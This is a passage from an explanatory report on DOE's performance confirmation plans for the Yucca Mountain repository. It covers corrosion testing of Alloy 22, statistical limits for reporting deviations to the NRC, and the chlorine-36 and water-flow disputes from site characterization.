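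DOE left localized corrosion from dust out of its performance assessment because it judged the consequences to be low. Dust monitoring is unusual among the twenty activities because it checks a decision to omit a process.

DOE planned to collect dust from the hot drift and other selected places after ventilation started, using a remotely operated vehicle with cameras and a sampling device. It would also collect metal specimens from the drifts and analyze the salts on them. Fans would spread dust throughout the repository for decades, so the samples would probably be representative of the dust on the packages at closure. They would be less useful for the period after closure, when debris would fall from the walls of the hot, unventilated drifts.

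### Watching representative packages

Section 63.134 requires both the monitored packages and their surroundings to be representative, but it is unclear what this means for the surroundings. Until closure, a typical package would sit in a ventilated drift, so DOE could meet the literal requirement by monitoring packages in ordinary drifts, where very little would happen to them. Packages in the hot drift would give better evidence about the long term, but until closure their surroundings would differ from those of almost every other package.

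DOE planned to monitor waste packages in the ordinary emplacement drifts. It described the hot-drift and dust activities as partly designed to cover packages that were representative in their materials, manufacture and surroundings. It had not decided how many packages to monitor, where, or for how long. In its table matching activities to the rule, DOE cited its general description of package testing for the requirement for representative surroundings, without naming a particular activity.

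Finding rare defects would require testing many packages. Suppose one package in 1,000 had a faulty weld, or 11 of the 11,000 packages DOE expected to emplace. A random sample of 100 packages would have only about a 10 percent chance of including a faulty one. A 95 percent chance would require about 2,600 packages, and the fault would still have to become visible before closure. DOE could improve the odds by choosing packages with unusual manufacturing records, but the sample would then no longer be representative.

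DOE expected to look for corrosion on the outside of the packages with remote cameras, and possibly to measure the pressure inside. A change in pressure could reveal a leak that no camera would show. However, a sensor inside a package would need a way to send its signal out through thick metal, and modifying the package to allow this would make it different from the others. The cameras would find damage such as a large dent or a patch of rust from a rail, but they could not measure the slow, even corrosion on which DOE's estimates of package lifetime mostly depend, because the loss of metal would be far too small to see.

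### How DOE tested Alloy 22

DOE could measure the small losses of metal from corrosion in a laboratory. Alloy 22 contains chromium, which reacts with oxygen to form a surface film only a few nanometers thick. This passive film separates the metal from its surroundings. As long as the film stays stable, the metal dissolves extremely slowly and at nearly the same rate everywhere, which is called general corrosion. DOE's thermodynamic calculations indicated that the film would remain stable, and DOE planned to check them by analyzing the film's structure and composition on test samples.

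The longest-running tests are the soaking experiments that began in the 1990s. Laboratory staff weigh each metal sample, called a coupon, before it goes into the solution and again after they have removed and cleaned it. The corrosion rate is:

rate = weight lost ÷ (density × surface area × time)

A coupon of Alloy 22 that measures 50 by 25 by 3 millimeters weighs about 33 grams. At a corrosion rate of 10 nanometers a year, it would lose about 1.3 milligrams in five years. If cleaning left an error of 0.3 milligrams, the error in the rate would be about 12 nanometers a year after a one-year test, which is larger than the rate itself. It would fall to about 2 nanometers a year after five years and 0.6 after 20, which is a good reason for DOE to leave some coupons in place for decades. Removing coupons at intervals would also show whether the rate fell as the film aged.

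Electrochemical tests take a day to a few weeks, so DOE could use them to test many more combinations of temperature and water chemistry. Corroding metal releases electrons, and researchers can calculate the corrosion rate from the resulting current. For Alloy 22, a current of one billionth of an ampere per square centimeter corresponds to about 10 nanometers of corrosion a year.

The same tests also show how close the metal is to localized corrosion, in which pits or crevices grow quickly while the rest of the surface stays protected. Researchers measure the open-circuit potential, the voltage the metal settles at on its own in a given solution, and compare it with the critical potential, above which localized corrosion can start. For example, a hypothetical metal with an open-circuit potential of 50 millivolts and a critical potential of 250 has a margin of 200. If its open-circuit potential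 rose by 220 millivolts over several years as the film thickened, the metal would become vulnerable, even though a two-week test had shown it to be safe. DOE could catch such a change by also measuring the potentials of the long-term coupons.

Heat can slowly rearrange the atoms in Alloy 22 into new crystal phases, which may weaken the metal or make it easier to corrode. This would take far too long to observe at repository temperatures, so during site characterization DOE aged samples in air in five furnaces at 400, 500, 550, 600 and 650°C, then used some of the samples in its corrosion tests. DOE's models projected little change in the base metal at repository temperatures, and DOE planned to check whether the same was true of welds and of metal that had been bent or hammered when cold.

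To apply the furnace results, DOE had to extrapolate to lower temperatures. The time a change takes usually follows this relation:

time = A × exp(Q ÷ (R × T))

Here T is the temperature in kelvins, R is the gas constant, A is a constant for the material, and Q is the activation energy, a measure of how strongly the process depends on temperature. Suppose a change takes one hour at 650°C. If Q is 280 kilojoules per mole, the same change would take more than 100 billion years at 200°C. If Q is 150 kilojoules per mole, it would take only about 13,000 years. DOE could estimate Q from the differences between the furnaces, but no furnace ran below 400°C, so the estimate would be wrong if a different process with a lower Q became dominant at lower temperatures. Running a cooler furnace for several decades would reduce the untested range, and performance confirmation would have given DOE the time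 to do it.

### From a century of data to a million years

A simple extrapolation shows both the strength and the weakness of the coupon data. It uses round, illustrative figures of the same order as those in DOE's design and models, and it assumes that an Alloy 22 shell 25 millimeters thick corrodes only from the outside and at a constant rate.

| Corrosion rate | Metal lost in 100 years | Metal lost in 10,000 years | Time to corrode through |
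|---|---|---|---|
| 5 nanometers a year | 0.0005 mm | 0.05 mm | 5 million years |
| 10 nanometers a year | 0.001 mm | 0.1 mm | 2.5 million years |
| 25 nanometers a year | 0.0025 mm | 0.25 mm | 1 million years |
| 100 nanometers a year | 0.01 mm | 1 mm | 250,000 years |

At 10 nanometers a year, a century of general corrosion would remove a thousandth of a millimeter, or 0.004 percent of the shell. The rate would have to be ten times higher to bring the lifetime down to 250,000 years. A few decades of weighing could easily detect the difference, so performance confirmation could provide strong evidence about this one process. General corrosion is likely to slow as the film matures, so assuming a constant rate probably overstates the loss.

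The calculation assumes that the same process continues for a million years, 10,000 times longer than the century of testing. Metal also corrodes faster at higher temperatures, so DOE would have to convert a rate measured in a warm tank into rates for a package that starts out much hotter and cools over thousands of years. An error in this conversion would affect the whole estimate, even if every coupon was weighed accurately.

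More seriously, weighing a coupon reveals almost nothing about damage in a small area. A pit 0.1 millimeters wide and 0.5 millimeters deep would remove about 0.03 milligrams of metal, while five years of general corrosion would remove 1.3 milligrams from the whole coupon. The pit would be 10,000 times deeper than the general loss, yet it would change the weight by less than the cleaning error in the earlier example. DOE planned to examine coupons with a scanning electron microscope, which could find such a pit.

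Cracks are even harder to detect by weight, because a crack can pass through the shell while removing almost no metal. Stress corrosion cracking occurs when a metal under tension is exposed to certain chemicals, and it is most likely near a weld, where stress remains after the metal cools. DOE listed this cracking among the properties it would test, but a small coupon does not carry the same stresses as the closure weld on a full-size package.

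Laboratory coupon tests also depend on the assumptions used to choose their solutions. If the solutions contain the wrong salts, results could be consistent across all the coupons and still be wrong for the repository. DOE planned to expose samples of Alloy 22, stainless steel and titanium in the hot drift partly to check for this error. It would withdraw some every few years, leave others in place until as late as closure, and analyze them in the same way as the laboratory coupons.

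DOE expected the hot drift to contain no liquid water, while the laboratory coupons sit in salt solutions, so the drift samples should corrode more slowly. Finding them almost untouched would support DOE's expectation of a dry drift with harmless dust, but it would not confirm the laboratory corrosion rate. Pits under the dust would be much more informative, because they would cast doubt on the decision to leave dust out of the performance assessment.

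### What happens inside a package

Section 63.134 requires laboratory experiments on the inside of the waste packages. DOE listed its two corrosion activities under this requirement, but they mostly concern the outer shell and the drip shield. Only waste form testing deals directly with the inside. A waste form is the radioactive material as DOE would dispose of it, such as spent fuel rods or solid high-level waste.

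If water or vapor entered a package through a crack, it would corrode the steel parts and the fuel together. The corrosion would use up some of the water and change its acidity, which affects how readily radionuclides dissolve. It might also produce colloids, tiny particles that can carry radionuclides with the water. DOE said these linked processes were hard to estimate in detail, which left its models of releases from a package uncertain.

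DOE planned to test waste on its own, waste in fuel rods, and rods inside mock-ups of a package. It would measure how much water collected from humid air, how the chemistry changed, and how much of the radionuclides most important to dose became mobile. DOE expected to use more water than was likely to enter a real package, to get a pessimistic result.

A mock-up lets researchers study a failed package without waiting for one to fail, but it cannot reproduce the age of the waste. By the time water reached the fuel in most packages, the fuel might have been underground for hundreds of thousands of years, and the metal tubes around it might have been damaged long before. Fresh samples could dissolve at a different rate, and adding water would not be enough for DOE to correct for that.

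DOE committed to continuing these tests at least until the early stages of waste emplacement, whereas it planned to run corrosion tests until closure. Ending these tests earlier could make sense, because the waste forms would not change much during the remaining decades and a well-designed experiment might settle the main questions sooner. But dissolution can slow as altered material builds up on the surface, so a test lasting only a few years might measure only the fast early stage. A longer series would show whether DOE's models had allowed for this slowing.

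## When a measurement became a reportable deviation

Over a century, the twenty activities would produce a great many readings, most of them slightly different from DOE's model predictions. DOE needed a way to distinguish ordinary scatter from differences it had to report to the NRC. The 2004 plan by Bechtel SAIC gives the fullest account of DOE's procedure. DOE accepted the plan only after the contractor clarified the passages on limits and notification.

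### What DOE had to report

The central duty, in section 63.132(d), is to compare results with "the original design bases and assumptions" and report significant differences. DOE's report must also cover what the differences mean for the repository's performance and any changes DOE recommends to the design or construction methods. The eCFR text does not define "significant", set a deadline, or give a numerical threshold for any measurement.

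The wording suggests that DOE should report a difference even if it believes the difference is harmless, because the paragraph requires DOE to report both "significant differences" and "their significance to repository performance." For example, if a drift wall moved three times as far as DOE had predicted, that would be a significant difference from the design basis even if DOE calculated that the dose would not change. On a narrower reading, a difference is significant only if it affects safety. DOE would then do the dose calculation before deciding whether to report, and the NRC might never see the results that DOE had judged harmless.

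Two other sections of Part 63 could apply to the same results. Section 63.73 requires DOE to notify the NRC promptly of deficiencies in the site, the design or the construction that could harm safety later if left uncorrected. It applies however DOE finds the deficiency, so it would also cover a bad weld that an inspector happened to notice.

Section 63.44 covers changes, tests and experiments, so it governs much of what DOE might do in response. DOE may change the facility or its procedures, or run a test that its application does not describe, without first getting an amendment from the NRC, provided the change or test meets a list of criteria. For example, it must not cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident. If it fails any criterion, DOE needs the NRC's approval.

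In its application, the U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) said that after notifying the NRC of a result and evaluating it, DOE would consider whether 63.73 or 63.44 also applied. It would also use the 63.44 process for its performance confirmation plans, so it would have to check any departure from a test it had described to the NRC against the same criteria.

### Baseline, expected range and condition limit

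For every parameter, DOE planned to set a baseline, an expected range and a condition limit. The baseline is the value or range of values on which the license application was based. DOE would take it from the inputs to the performance assessment, the reports supporting those inputs or, for features such as tunnel supports, the design documents. About 300 of the inputs were probability distributions instead of single numbers, so many baselines would be ranges.

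The expected range is the part of the baseline within which DOE would take no action. The condition limit lies outside that range, and a result beyond it would lead to a detailed evaluation and probably a notice to the NRC. A limit could also be a trend, such as a steady rise that would eventually become a problem. For some parameters only one direction is harmful. A corrosion rate is a concern only when it is too high, but a change in groundwater acidity could matter in either direction.

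Suppose, with invented numbers, that DOE's models use corrosion rates of 2 to 15 nanometers a year and DOE sets the condition limit at 25. A measured rate of 12 would need no action, and a rate of 30 would exceed the limit. A rate of 18 is harder to classify. Bechtel SAIC's passage on notification covers results that differ significantly from the expected range in a harmful direction, which could include 18. The license application ties notification to results that exceed the condition limit, which 18 does not. DOE would have had to settle in the test plan whether such a result required notification.

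DOE also had a lot of freedom in placing the limit. According to Bechtel SAIC, the limit would come from a scientific judgment of variance and stay within the range where the models still showed compliance with the dose limits. If the models showed compliance at rates up to 100 nanometers a year, limits of 25 and 80 would both qualify. With a limit of 80, DOE could measure a rate of 60, four times the highest rate in its models, without crossing the limit. The corrosion model would be wrong, but the repository would still appear to comply. DOE intended to keep substantial margins between its limits and any value that would weaken the case for compliance, but it did not say how large.

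### The three test plans that existed

Bechtel SAIC left the numerical limits to the test plans. Only the plans for precipitation, seismicity and construction effects existed by 2008, so DOE had not yet set condition limits for the other seventeen activities. DOE planned to write the seepage plan before digging the repository and the groundwater monitoring plan during construction. It planned to write the plan for the rock around the hot drift only after operations began.

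The baseline in the precipitation plan is the range of rainfall in the synthetic records that DOE used in its performance assessment. These records are artificial weather histories that represent many possible years. According to the NRC staff's review, DOE would compare readings from its six stations with that range and look for a trend at each station.

The 190 to 300 millimeters of annual precipitation in DOE's models is a range of long-term averages, not a condition limit, and a single desert year can easily fall outside it. A year with 100 millimeters would probably be just a dry year, but ten such years in a row would be much harder to reconcile with a long-term average of 190.

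The ground motion that would trigger a tunnel inspection is different from a condition limit, because a strong earthquake could reach it and still be consistent with DOE's estimate of how often such earthquakes occur. Conversely, a long series of small earthquakes, none strong enough to trigger an inspection, could show that DOE had underestimated the frequency of earthquakes near the site. DOE would notice this only by comparing the whole record with its seismic analysis.

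For construction effects, the natural quantities to set limits on are tunnel wall movement and the rock stiffness that DOE calculates from it. In the earlier example, DOE would expect the wall to move about 1.5 millimeters. A hypothetical limit of 3 millimeters would flag rock half as stiff as DOE had assumed.

### From a reading to a report

DOE would first confirm that the instrument was working and correctly calibrated. It would then test statistically whether the new data could have come from the same population as the baseline data. If the two differed significantly, DOE would estimate how much the difference changed the repository's predicted performance.

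The method for this estimate depends on the kind of data. Some measurements, such as rock density, are direct inputs to the performance assessment. For these, DOE could first use its existing sensitivity studies, which show how the dose responds to each input. If serious doubt remained, DOE would rerun the model with the new data and the same sequence of random numbers, to limit the chance that a change in the result came from random sampling instead of the new data.

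DOE would compare measurements that are not inputs, such as temperatures in the hot drift, with a prediction made before the test, and review the model if they disagreed. A few measurements would check assumptions that DOE did not model, such as the performance assessment's assumption that crews can seal the shafts and boreholes well enough to leave the rock no worse than before. If a test seal leaked badly, DOE might redesign it and test it again before considering any effect on dose.

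A program this large would produce many false alarms. If DOE tested 200 parameters a year at the 95 percent confidence level, it would expect about ten apparent differences a year, or about 1,000 over a century, even if every model were correct. This is a good reason to leave a gap between the expected range and the condition limit.

But making the test less sensitive would increase the risk of missing a real difference. Bechtel SAIC wanted DOE to design its tests to keep that risk acceptably low. It warned that a short record of a cyclical quantity might capture only part of a cycle and so could hide a difference that a longer record would reveal.

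To evaluate trends, DOE would fit a line to past readings and calculate the range in which the next reading should fall, for example with 95 percent confidence. A reading outside that range would prompt a closer look. If a few unusual readings had created an apparent trend, DOE would not treat the trend as needing correction, but would check whether it needed a better way to measure the parameter.

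DOE would enter any unexpected condition, favorable or unfavorable, in its Corrective Action Program, its internal system for recording and resolving problems. It would notify the NRC promptly of unfavorable results but report favorable ones in detail only after evaluating them. In both cases, DOE would make every decision before it reported to the NRC.

| Step | Test that DOE would apply | Time allowed |
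|---|---|---|
| Set the baseline, range and limit | Scientific judgment and sensitivity studies | Before the test starts |
| Record the result internally | Whether it falls outside what the test plan allows | Set in the test plan |
| Notify the NRC | Whether it differs significantly in a harmful direction | "Promptly" |
| Send an evaluation report | Effect on the design and the performance assessment | After the notice, with no fixed period |

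The evaluation report would compare the result with the information behind the application. Where appropriate, it would propose corrective action and estimate how the changes would affect the performance assessment. DOE could also recommend no action, which Bechtel SAIC expected when there was only a small probability that the average dose would rise at all. DOE would still report the finding then, which fits the broader reading of 63.132(d).

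A result could be statistically significant and still have little effect on risk. Bechtel SAIC gave the example of a drip shield corrosion rate that rises over several years. The rise might be real, but the shields might contribute little to the overall risk, and improvements elsewhere might even have lowered that risk. DOE can reasonably consider this when deciding whether to redesign something, but it is a poor reason to withhold a report, because an improvement in one barrier does not make the model of another barrier correct.

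### A drip in a sealed alcove

The following case is invented, but DOE's documents describe the steps. Suppose DOE has ten sealed alcoves with cameras. Its seepage model predicts drips at 10 percent of locations across the repository, but none in one of the alcoves, because the rock there should carry all the water around the opening. The camera in that alcove shows water dripping from the roof.

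DOE would first have to decide whether the water was seepage, condensation from the alcove's damp air, or water left over from construction. It would try to collect a sample, because the water's chemistry could help identify the source. DOE would learn little about the seepage model from condensation. If the drip stopped before anyone could collect enough water, DOE might never identify the source, and it would have to decide how to record an unexplained observation.

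DOE then has to compare the drip with the condition limit, and the result depends on how it wrote the test plan. If the plan sets a separate limit for each alcove, a single drip exceeds the limit in any alcove where the model predicts none. If the plan compares all ten alcoves with the predicted 10 percent, DOE should expect one wet alcove.

With this second approach, a test at the 95 percent confidence level would not find a significant difference until four of the ten alcoves were wet. If the model is right, the chance of four or more wet alcoves is about 1 percent, while the chance of three or more is about 7 percent, which is above the test's 5 percent limit. Even if the true share of wet locations were 30 percent, three times the prediction, DOE would miss the error about 65 percent of the time because fewer than four alcoves would be wet.

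Comparing each alcove with the model would catch errors in where it predicts water will flow, and comparing all the alcoves together would test its estimate of the total. DOE wanted to learn about both, so a good test plan would include a limit for each alcove and a pooled limit. With only the pooled limit, the drip would count as normal.

If the plan does include a limit for each alcove, DOE records the drip in the Corrective Action Program and notifies the NRC, because water in a drift is an unfavorable result. The word "promptly" leaves some room on timing, so DOE could notify the NRC when the camera first shows water or wait several months for the chemical analysis. Notifying the NRC at the first sighting would be safer, since DOE would send the detailed evaluation later anyway.

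DOE next has to explain why the model was wrong. More water than expected might be reaching the alcove, or the rock might be less able to divert it. Suppose the model assumes that between 5 and 50 millimeters of water a year flow through this part of the mountain, and that dripping begins only at a flow somewhere between 200 and 400. With these ranges, the model can never produce a drip. If DOE lowers the minimum flow at which dripping might begin from 200 to 30, a drip becomes possible, and the observation no longer contradicts the model.

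DOE has now widened a range to fit the result. This can be legitimate, because the original range may have been too narrow. But the widened model still does not explain the drip well. If every value in each range is equally likely, only about 1.2 percent of locations in that part of the mountain would drip. DOE could test the change by building ten more alcoves in the same rock. Under the widened model, the probability that two or more of them would drip is less than 1 percent. If two did, DOE would need a different explanation, such as a fast path that the model leaves out.

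The next step is to decide whether the drip affects dose. In the February 2008 addendum to the plan, DOE rated the importance of drift seepage as low for the first 10,000 years. It expected the drip shields to keep water off the packages for about 200,000 years, so in most simulations extra water in the drifts would have little effect during that time. DOE rated seepage as medium for the later period because it matters more after about 400,000 years, once the shields have failed and corrosion has opened holes in the packages.

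DOE could therefore accurately report little change in its modeled dose for the first 10,000 years. That result depends on the drip shields, so an unexpected finding about the rock would count as unimportant because of a barrier that had not yet been needed.

DOE could not change the percolation rate that Part 63 sets for the period after 10,000 years, but it could raise its estimate of the share of that water that enters the drifts. In the long run, a higher estimate might change the calculated dose more than anything in the first 10,000 years.

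The water's chemistry might matter more than its amount. The same addendum rated the chemical conditions around the packages as highly important in the first 10,000 years, on the pessimistic assumption that the shields fail to divert water. If the sample contained a much more corrosive mix of salts than DOE had assumed, the chemistry could be a significant difference even if the drip was not.

Finally, DOE has to recommend a response. It could propose no action, or it could build more alcoves to learn how common the drips are. If it wanted to leave a wet stretch of drift empty, it would check that design change against 63.44 and ask the NRC for approval if the change failed the criteria. If it concluded that the water could harm safety later, it would also have to treat the condition as a deficiency under 63.73.

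### How a revised range could hide a deviation

After the evaluation, DOE might update the expected range. Bechtel SAIC anticipated that DOE would periodically need to reevaluate its baseline predictions and recalculate the range of acceptable results. In the invented case, the new range would allow for some drips in that part of the mountain, so a drip in another alcove there might not need a report.

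Updating the model makes scientific sense, since DOE should not keep comparing new data with a model it knows to be wrong. But 63.132(d) requires a comparison with the *original* design bases and assumptions. The simplest way to satisfy both needs would be to compare new data with both the current model and the model in the license application. DOE does not clearly commit to this in its documents, which refer to comparisons with the application but also to revising the plan to reflect the latest performance assessment.

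Small revisions could also add up. If DOE made ten revisions over several decades and each raised the calculated dose by 3 percent, the total increase would be about 34 percent, though DOE might have judged each one too small to matter. DOE planned to guard against this by regularly reviewing the results of all the activities together and periodically considering whether to rerun the whole performance assessment. These reviews would work best if DOE also recorded whether each revision raised or lowered the dose. Corrections should sometimes do one and sometimes the other, and because DOE had built many pessimistic assumptions into its models, a long run of increases would be a warning sign.

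### DOE as the judge of its own results

The main objection to this procedure is that DOE both defines a deviation and decides whether one has occurred. It chooses the baseline, sets the limit, selects the statistical test and calculates the effect on dose. It also has a strong interest in finding nothing wrong, because a serious deviation could delay the repository or force an expensive redesign. The dose calculation has another weakness, because DOE would use its performance assessment to decide whether evidence against part of that assessment was important.

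The usual reply is that the NRC can check DOE's claims itself. It can inspect the site and the records, and it can require tests or carry out its own. Because the NRC would receive each new test plan before the test started, its staff could object to a limit before any result depended on it. The NRC could also use its own model of the repository to check a claim that a deviation had little effect on dose.

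It also makes practical sense for DOE to set the limits, because its specialists would know the instruments and the rock best, and a regulator that wrote every limit would end up defending its own choices when a result crossed one. Whoever sets the limits, setting them in advance makes an awkward result much harder to explain away.

That protection is weaker for activities that were already under way. DOE had been watching for seepage in sealed alcoves since site characterization, but it would not write the test plan until shortly before construction. So it would have years of results when it chose the limits, and could, even unintentionally, set them just beyond the values it had already seen. DOE could reduce this problem by basing the limits only on the model in the application and publishing the earlier data alongside them.

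The NRC's opportunity to object also gives it less control than a requirement to approve changes would. The NRC staff recognized that DOE could change its activities and parameters during construction and operation. Under 63.44, DOE would decide for itself whether a change to a plan needed the NRC's approval. The staff would have to watch for loosened limits among many other documents for a century.

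The objection would be much weaker if the NRC regularly received all the data, including results that DOE considered normal. The staff could then apply their own limits and find deviations that DOE had missed or that its limits had excluded. Bechtel SAIC planned routine reports so that the NRC would be following each activity before anything unusual happened. In 2004, however, DOE and the NRC had not yet settled what those reports would contain or how often DOE would send them.

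## Site measurements that challenged the models before licensing

The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) never emplaced waste, so it never had to report a deviation in a loaded drift. The closest thing to an operating record comes from site characterization, when measurements, or doubts about them, challenged DOE's models in four episodes. These episodes involved the same kinds of work that DOE planned to continue as performance confirmation, which included hydrologic tests in the exploratory tunnels and laboratory corrosion tests. In each episode DOE commissioned a new study, revised a model or planned more sampling, but it never withdrew its conclusion that the repository would comply.

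### Chlorine-36 at repository depth

DOE expected the Paintbrush nonwelded unit, the softer layer above the repository, to slow descending water, and the water in the pores of the welded rock below to be almost stagnant. In 1995 scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory began testing both ideas in the Exploratory Studies Facility, an 8-kilometer tunnel that crews were then digging through the mountain. They washed salts out of rock samples and measured how much of the chlorine was chlorine-36.

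Cosmic rays constantly make a little radioactive chlorine-36 in the atmosphere, and nuclear tests in the Pacific in the 1950s and early 1960s made far more. Rain and dust carried chlorine-36 from both sources to the ground. Ratios in this section are chlorine-36 atoms per quadrillion (10¹⁵) chlorine atoms. Today's natural ratio at Yucca Mountain is about 500. More than 10,000 years ago it reached about 1,100, so the Los Alamos team took only ratios above 1,250 as a sign of water from the bomb-test years.

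A small share of young water is enough to raise the ratio above that threshold. If bomb-era water has a ratio of 10,000, older water has a ratio of 500, and both have the same chloride concentration, a mixture with 8 percent bomb-era water has a ratio of about 1,250.

In April 1996 the Las Vegas Sun reported the first results from 52 samples, with chlorine-36 clustered at five places along the first 3,400 meters of tunnel. By September 1998 Los Alamos had found ratios above 1,250 in 37 of 288 samples, according to the U.S. Geological Survey's *Chlorine-36 Validation Study at Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2006). The Los Alamos conference paper *Chlorine-36 investigations of groundwater infiltration in the Exploratory Studies Facility* took such ratios to mean that water had reached the sampled depth, 200 to 300 meters below the surface, in less than 40 years.

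Most of the high values came from the northern part of the tunnel. Los Alamos explained them with a model in which water moves quickly only where a fault cuts through the Paintbrush layer. The team took 234 samples at faults, fractures and similar features, and 15 percent of them exceeded the threshold, compared with 4 percent of the 54 samples it took at regular intervals.

Earlier measurements had already given some reason to worry about contamination. Rock cuttings from an earlier borehole drilled from the surface had ratios of up to 27,040, far more than fallout could explain. Crews had previously used the drilling equipment near an old nuclear rocket test site where the soil was heavily contaminated with chlorine-36. Solid core from the same borehole had lower ratios, from 1,152 to 7,937, though the highest was still far above the threshold.

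DOE convened a formal peer review in January 1998. The reviewers concluded that bomb fallout was the only plausible source of the high ratios, although they did not examine contamination in detail. They recommended checking the result with other isotopes, especially tritium, which the bomb tests had also produced.

DOE then asked the U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) to design an independent check, which the USGS carried out with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. In 1999 crews drilled 50 new boreholes into the tunnel wall, 40 around the Sundance fault and ten around the Drill Hole Wash fault, where high ratios had been common. The USGS assumed that sampling the same zones closely enough would yield a similar share of high ratios.

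Livermore's first measured ratios were all below 250, but its method was at fault. It ground the rock while washing out the salts, and the grinding also released chloride from inside the rock, which has a ratio of only about 50. Mixing equal amounts of chloride with ratios of 1,250 and 50 gives 650, so the method could hide bomb-era water. The participants spent the next phase comparing ways of washing the rock and settled on soaking it for one hour.

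| Samples from around the Sundance fault | Ratio of chlorine-36 to chlorine (× 10⁻¹⁵) |
|---|---|
| Los Alamos, earlier samples (34 analyses) | 19 above 1,250, one of them 4,108 |
| USGS and Livermore, new boreholes (34 samples) | 137 to 615 |
| USGS and Livermore, older core (6 samples) | 226 to 717 |
| Los Alamos, older core (7 samples) | 1,016 to 8,558 |

The 34 low results are stronger evidence against the Los Alamos findings if high ratios should have been common. If 13 percent of samples had high ratios, as in the whole Los Alamos collection, there would be only about a 1 percent chance of all 34 falling below the threshold. If the share were 4 percent, as in the regularly spaced samples, the chance would be more than a quarter. The new boreholes were also regularly spaced, but the USGS had put them where high values clustered, so the higher share seems the fairer comparison.

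The teams' disagreement over the older core is harder to explain by sampling. The core came from three boreholes drilled near the Sundance fault before the check began, and the two teams divided it so that their pieces at least partly overlapped. Each team got results like its own previous ones. But when Los Alamos and Livermore separately processed salt solutions that the USGS had prepared, their results agreed. The difference therefore probably arose before the solutions were prepared, in the choice of rock or in crushing and washing it.

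The USGS suspected contamination. Los Alamos reports had mentioned laboratory rooms and equipment with unacceptable levels of chlorine-36, though the team said it had avoided them. The tunnel's fans also drew in unfiltered air, and soil a few kilometers away had chlorine-36 ratios about a hundred times the high values in the tunnel. Los Alamos answered that a typical sample with a high ratio held some 250 times as much chlorine-36 as its average blank, a test run without rock to measure what the laboratory adds. It also argued that contamination would not affect samples taken near faults more than others.

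Neither explanation easily accounted for one result. Finer particles should release more of the rock's own chloride and so give lower ratios, but in the Los Alamos core finer particles gave higher ratios, with the highest from the finest material. Los Alamos thought the pattern was too consistent to come from stray contamination. The U.S. Geological Survey report concluded that nobody yet understood well enough where the chloride came from.

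Tritium measurements did not resolve the dispute either. The teams disagreed about how much tritium indicated water from after 1952. The USGS set the threshold at 2.0 tritium units and Los Alamos at 1.4. By either threshold, parts of the two sloping entrance ramps and one alcove off the main tunnel contained modern water. Almost none of the 52 new core samples from the disputed fault zones clearly exceeded either threshold. In a second tunnel, one sample measured 9.8 tritium units only 4 meters from a sample with a chlorine-36 ratio of 4,890, but a repeat measurement in the same borehole found less than 0.1.

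A third team, at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, collected new data to find out why the first two disagreed. In *Bomb-Pulse Chlorine-36 at the Proposed Yucca Mountain Repository Horizon* (2006), the team reported signs of bomb-era water in rock from the Drill Hole Wash fault but not at four other sites in the tunnel. The USGS report had recommended another independent study with new samples. The work stopped in 2006 because the funding ended, according to *Are Arid Regions Always that Appropriate for Waste Disposal?* (2020), a review by Tyler, a hydrologist at the University of Nevada, Reno.

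Ten years after the first results, DOE still did not know whether they were right. Most models of the site included fast paths by then anyway, though Tyler notes that few field data supported them. That made the dispute less urgent for the safety case, because a small amount of young water is compatible with most of the water being old. Carbon-14 in the mountain's gases suggests an average age of several thousand years at repository depth. But DOE could not use the disputed samples to determine how many fast paths there were or how much water they carried, and a seepage model needs both numbers.

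According to one published history, the later studies failed to confirm widespread fast paths. Tyler points out that a writer could also cite the same studies as confirming fast paths, and that both statements would be correct.

### Rising estimates of water flow

Early supporters of a site above the water table expected it to be simpler to analyze. The USGS paper *Disposal of high-level nuclear waste above the water table in arid regions* (1983) argued that many aspects of a repository's performance would be "much easier to predict" above the water table than below it. With so little rain, very little water seemed likely to flow through the rock.

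The estimates, which Tyler collects, rose for about two decades:

| Estimate | Flow through the mountain (millimeters a year) |
|---|---|
| Early temperature measurements | 1 to 2, moving upward |
| Another early estimate | 0.003 to 0.02 |
| Early best estimate, within a range of 0 to 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Later infiltration modeling, average over the area | 5 to 10 |
| Later estimates from chloride in the rock's water | up to about 15 |
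| Average including wetter future climates | up to 41 |

Several kinds of evidence raised the estimates of how much water seeps into the mountain. Researchers found pockets of water trapped above the water table that were too young for the low estimates to explain. Infiltration studies at the surface then showed that water could get past the plants and thin soils, and the infiltration model gave up to 250 millimeters a year in a few places. The USGS summary *Hydrology of Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001) gave 5 to 10 millimeters a year for the present climate.

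No single measurement showed that the old estimate was wrong, because nobody could measure the flow directly. The EPA noted that existing estimates came from a mixture of indirect methods and that the actual quantity "has not been accurately determined". A condition limit for this parameter would therefore have had to apply to a calculated value, and DOE would have seen the deviation grow over years as the results of different methods converged.

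The higher figures also changed scientists' understanding of how water moved. The solid rock between fractures can carry only a limited flow. If that limit is 0.5 millimeters a year and 5 millimeters arrive, at least nine-tenths of the water has to travel through fractures. By the mid-1990s scientists had accepted that much of the water moved through fractures for at least part of the way.

Flow through fractures instead of pores shortens the travel time more than the tenfold increase in flow does, because the same flow moves faster when it fills less of the rock. With illustrative figures, a flow of 0.5 millimeters a year through pores that fill a tenth of the rock advances 5 millimeters a year and takes 60,000 years to descend 300 meters. A flow of 5 millimeters a year through the same pores takes 6,000 years. The same flow through fractures alone, which fill one ten-thousandth of the rock,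 takes six years.

When the U.S. Department of Energy's *Consultation Draft, Yucca Mountain Site, Nevada Research and Development Area, Nevada* (1988) set out plans for studying the site, a short groundwater travel time would have been a legal problem. NRC rules then required groundwater to take at least 1,000 years to travel from the disturbed rock around a repository to the accessible environment. Critics have since accused the government of dropping criteria that the mountain could not meet. The National Academy of Sciences committee advised against such separate requirements in 1995, before the chlorine-36 finding became public, so that finding cannot have prompted the advice. But the NRC knew of both the chlorine-36 and the higher flow when it left the requirement out of Part 63 in 2001. The old minimum also covered the path away from the repository, while the chlorine-36 samples showed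 only how fast water might reach the repository.

It is less clear whether the extra water led DOE to add the drip shields. DOE's 1988 plans put waste packages in boreholes drilled into the floor or walls of the tunnels. It added the shields to its design at the end of the 1990s, after the estimates had risen. The higher estimates could explain the change. The rock above a package 5 meters long in a drift 5.5 meters wide would receive about 14 liters of water a year at the old best estimate and up to 275 liters at the new one, though most of it might then flow around the drift. But the timing does not establish the cause, because the shields also protect the packages from falling rock and would have made sense as backup protection even with the lower flow.

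The performance assessment changed because DOE put the higher flow into its models, but DOE's conclusion stayed the same. With the drip shields in the design, most of the increase in water had little effect on the calculated dose in the first 10,000 years.

### The infiltration records

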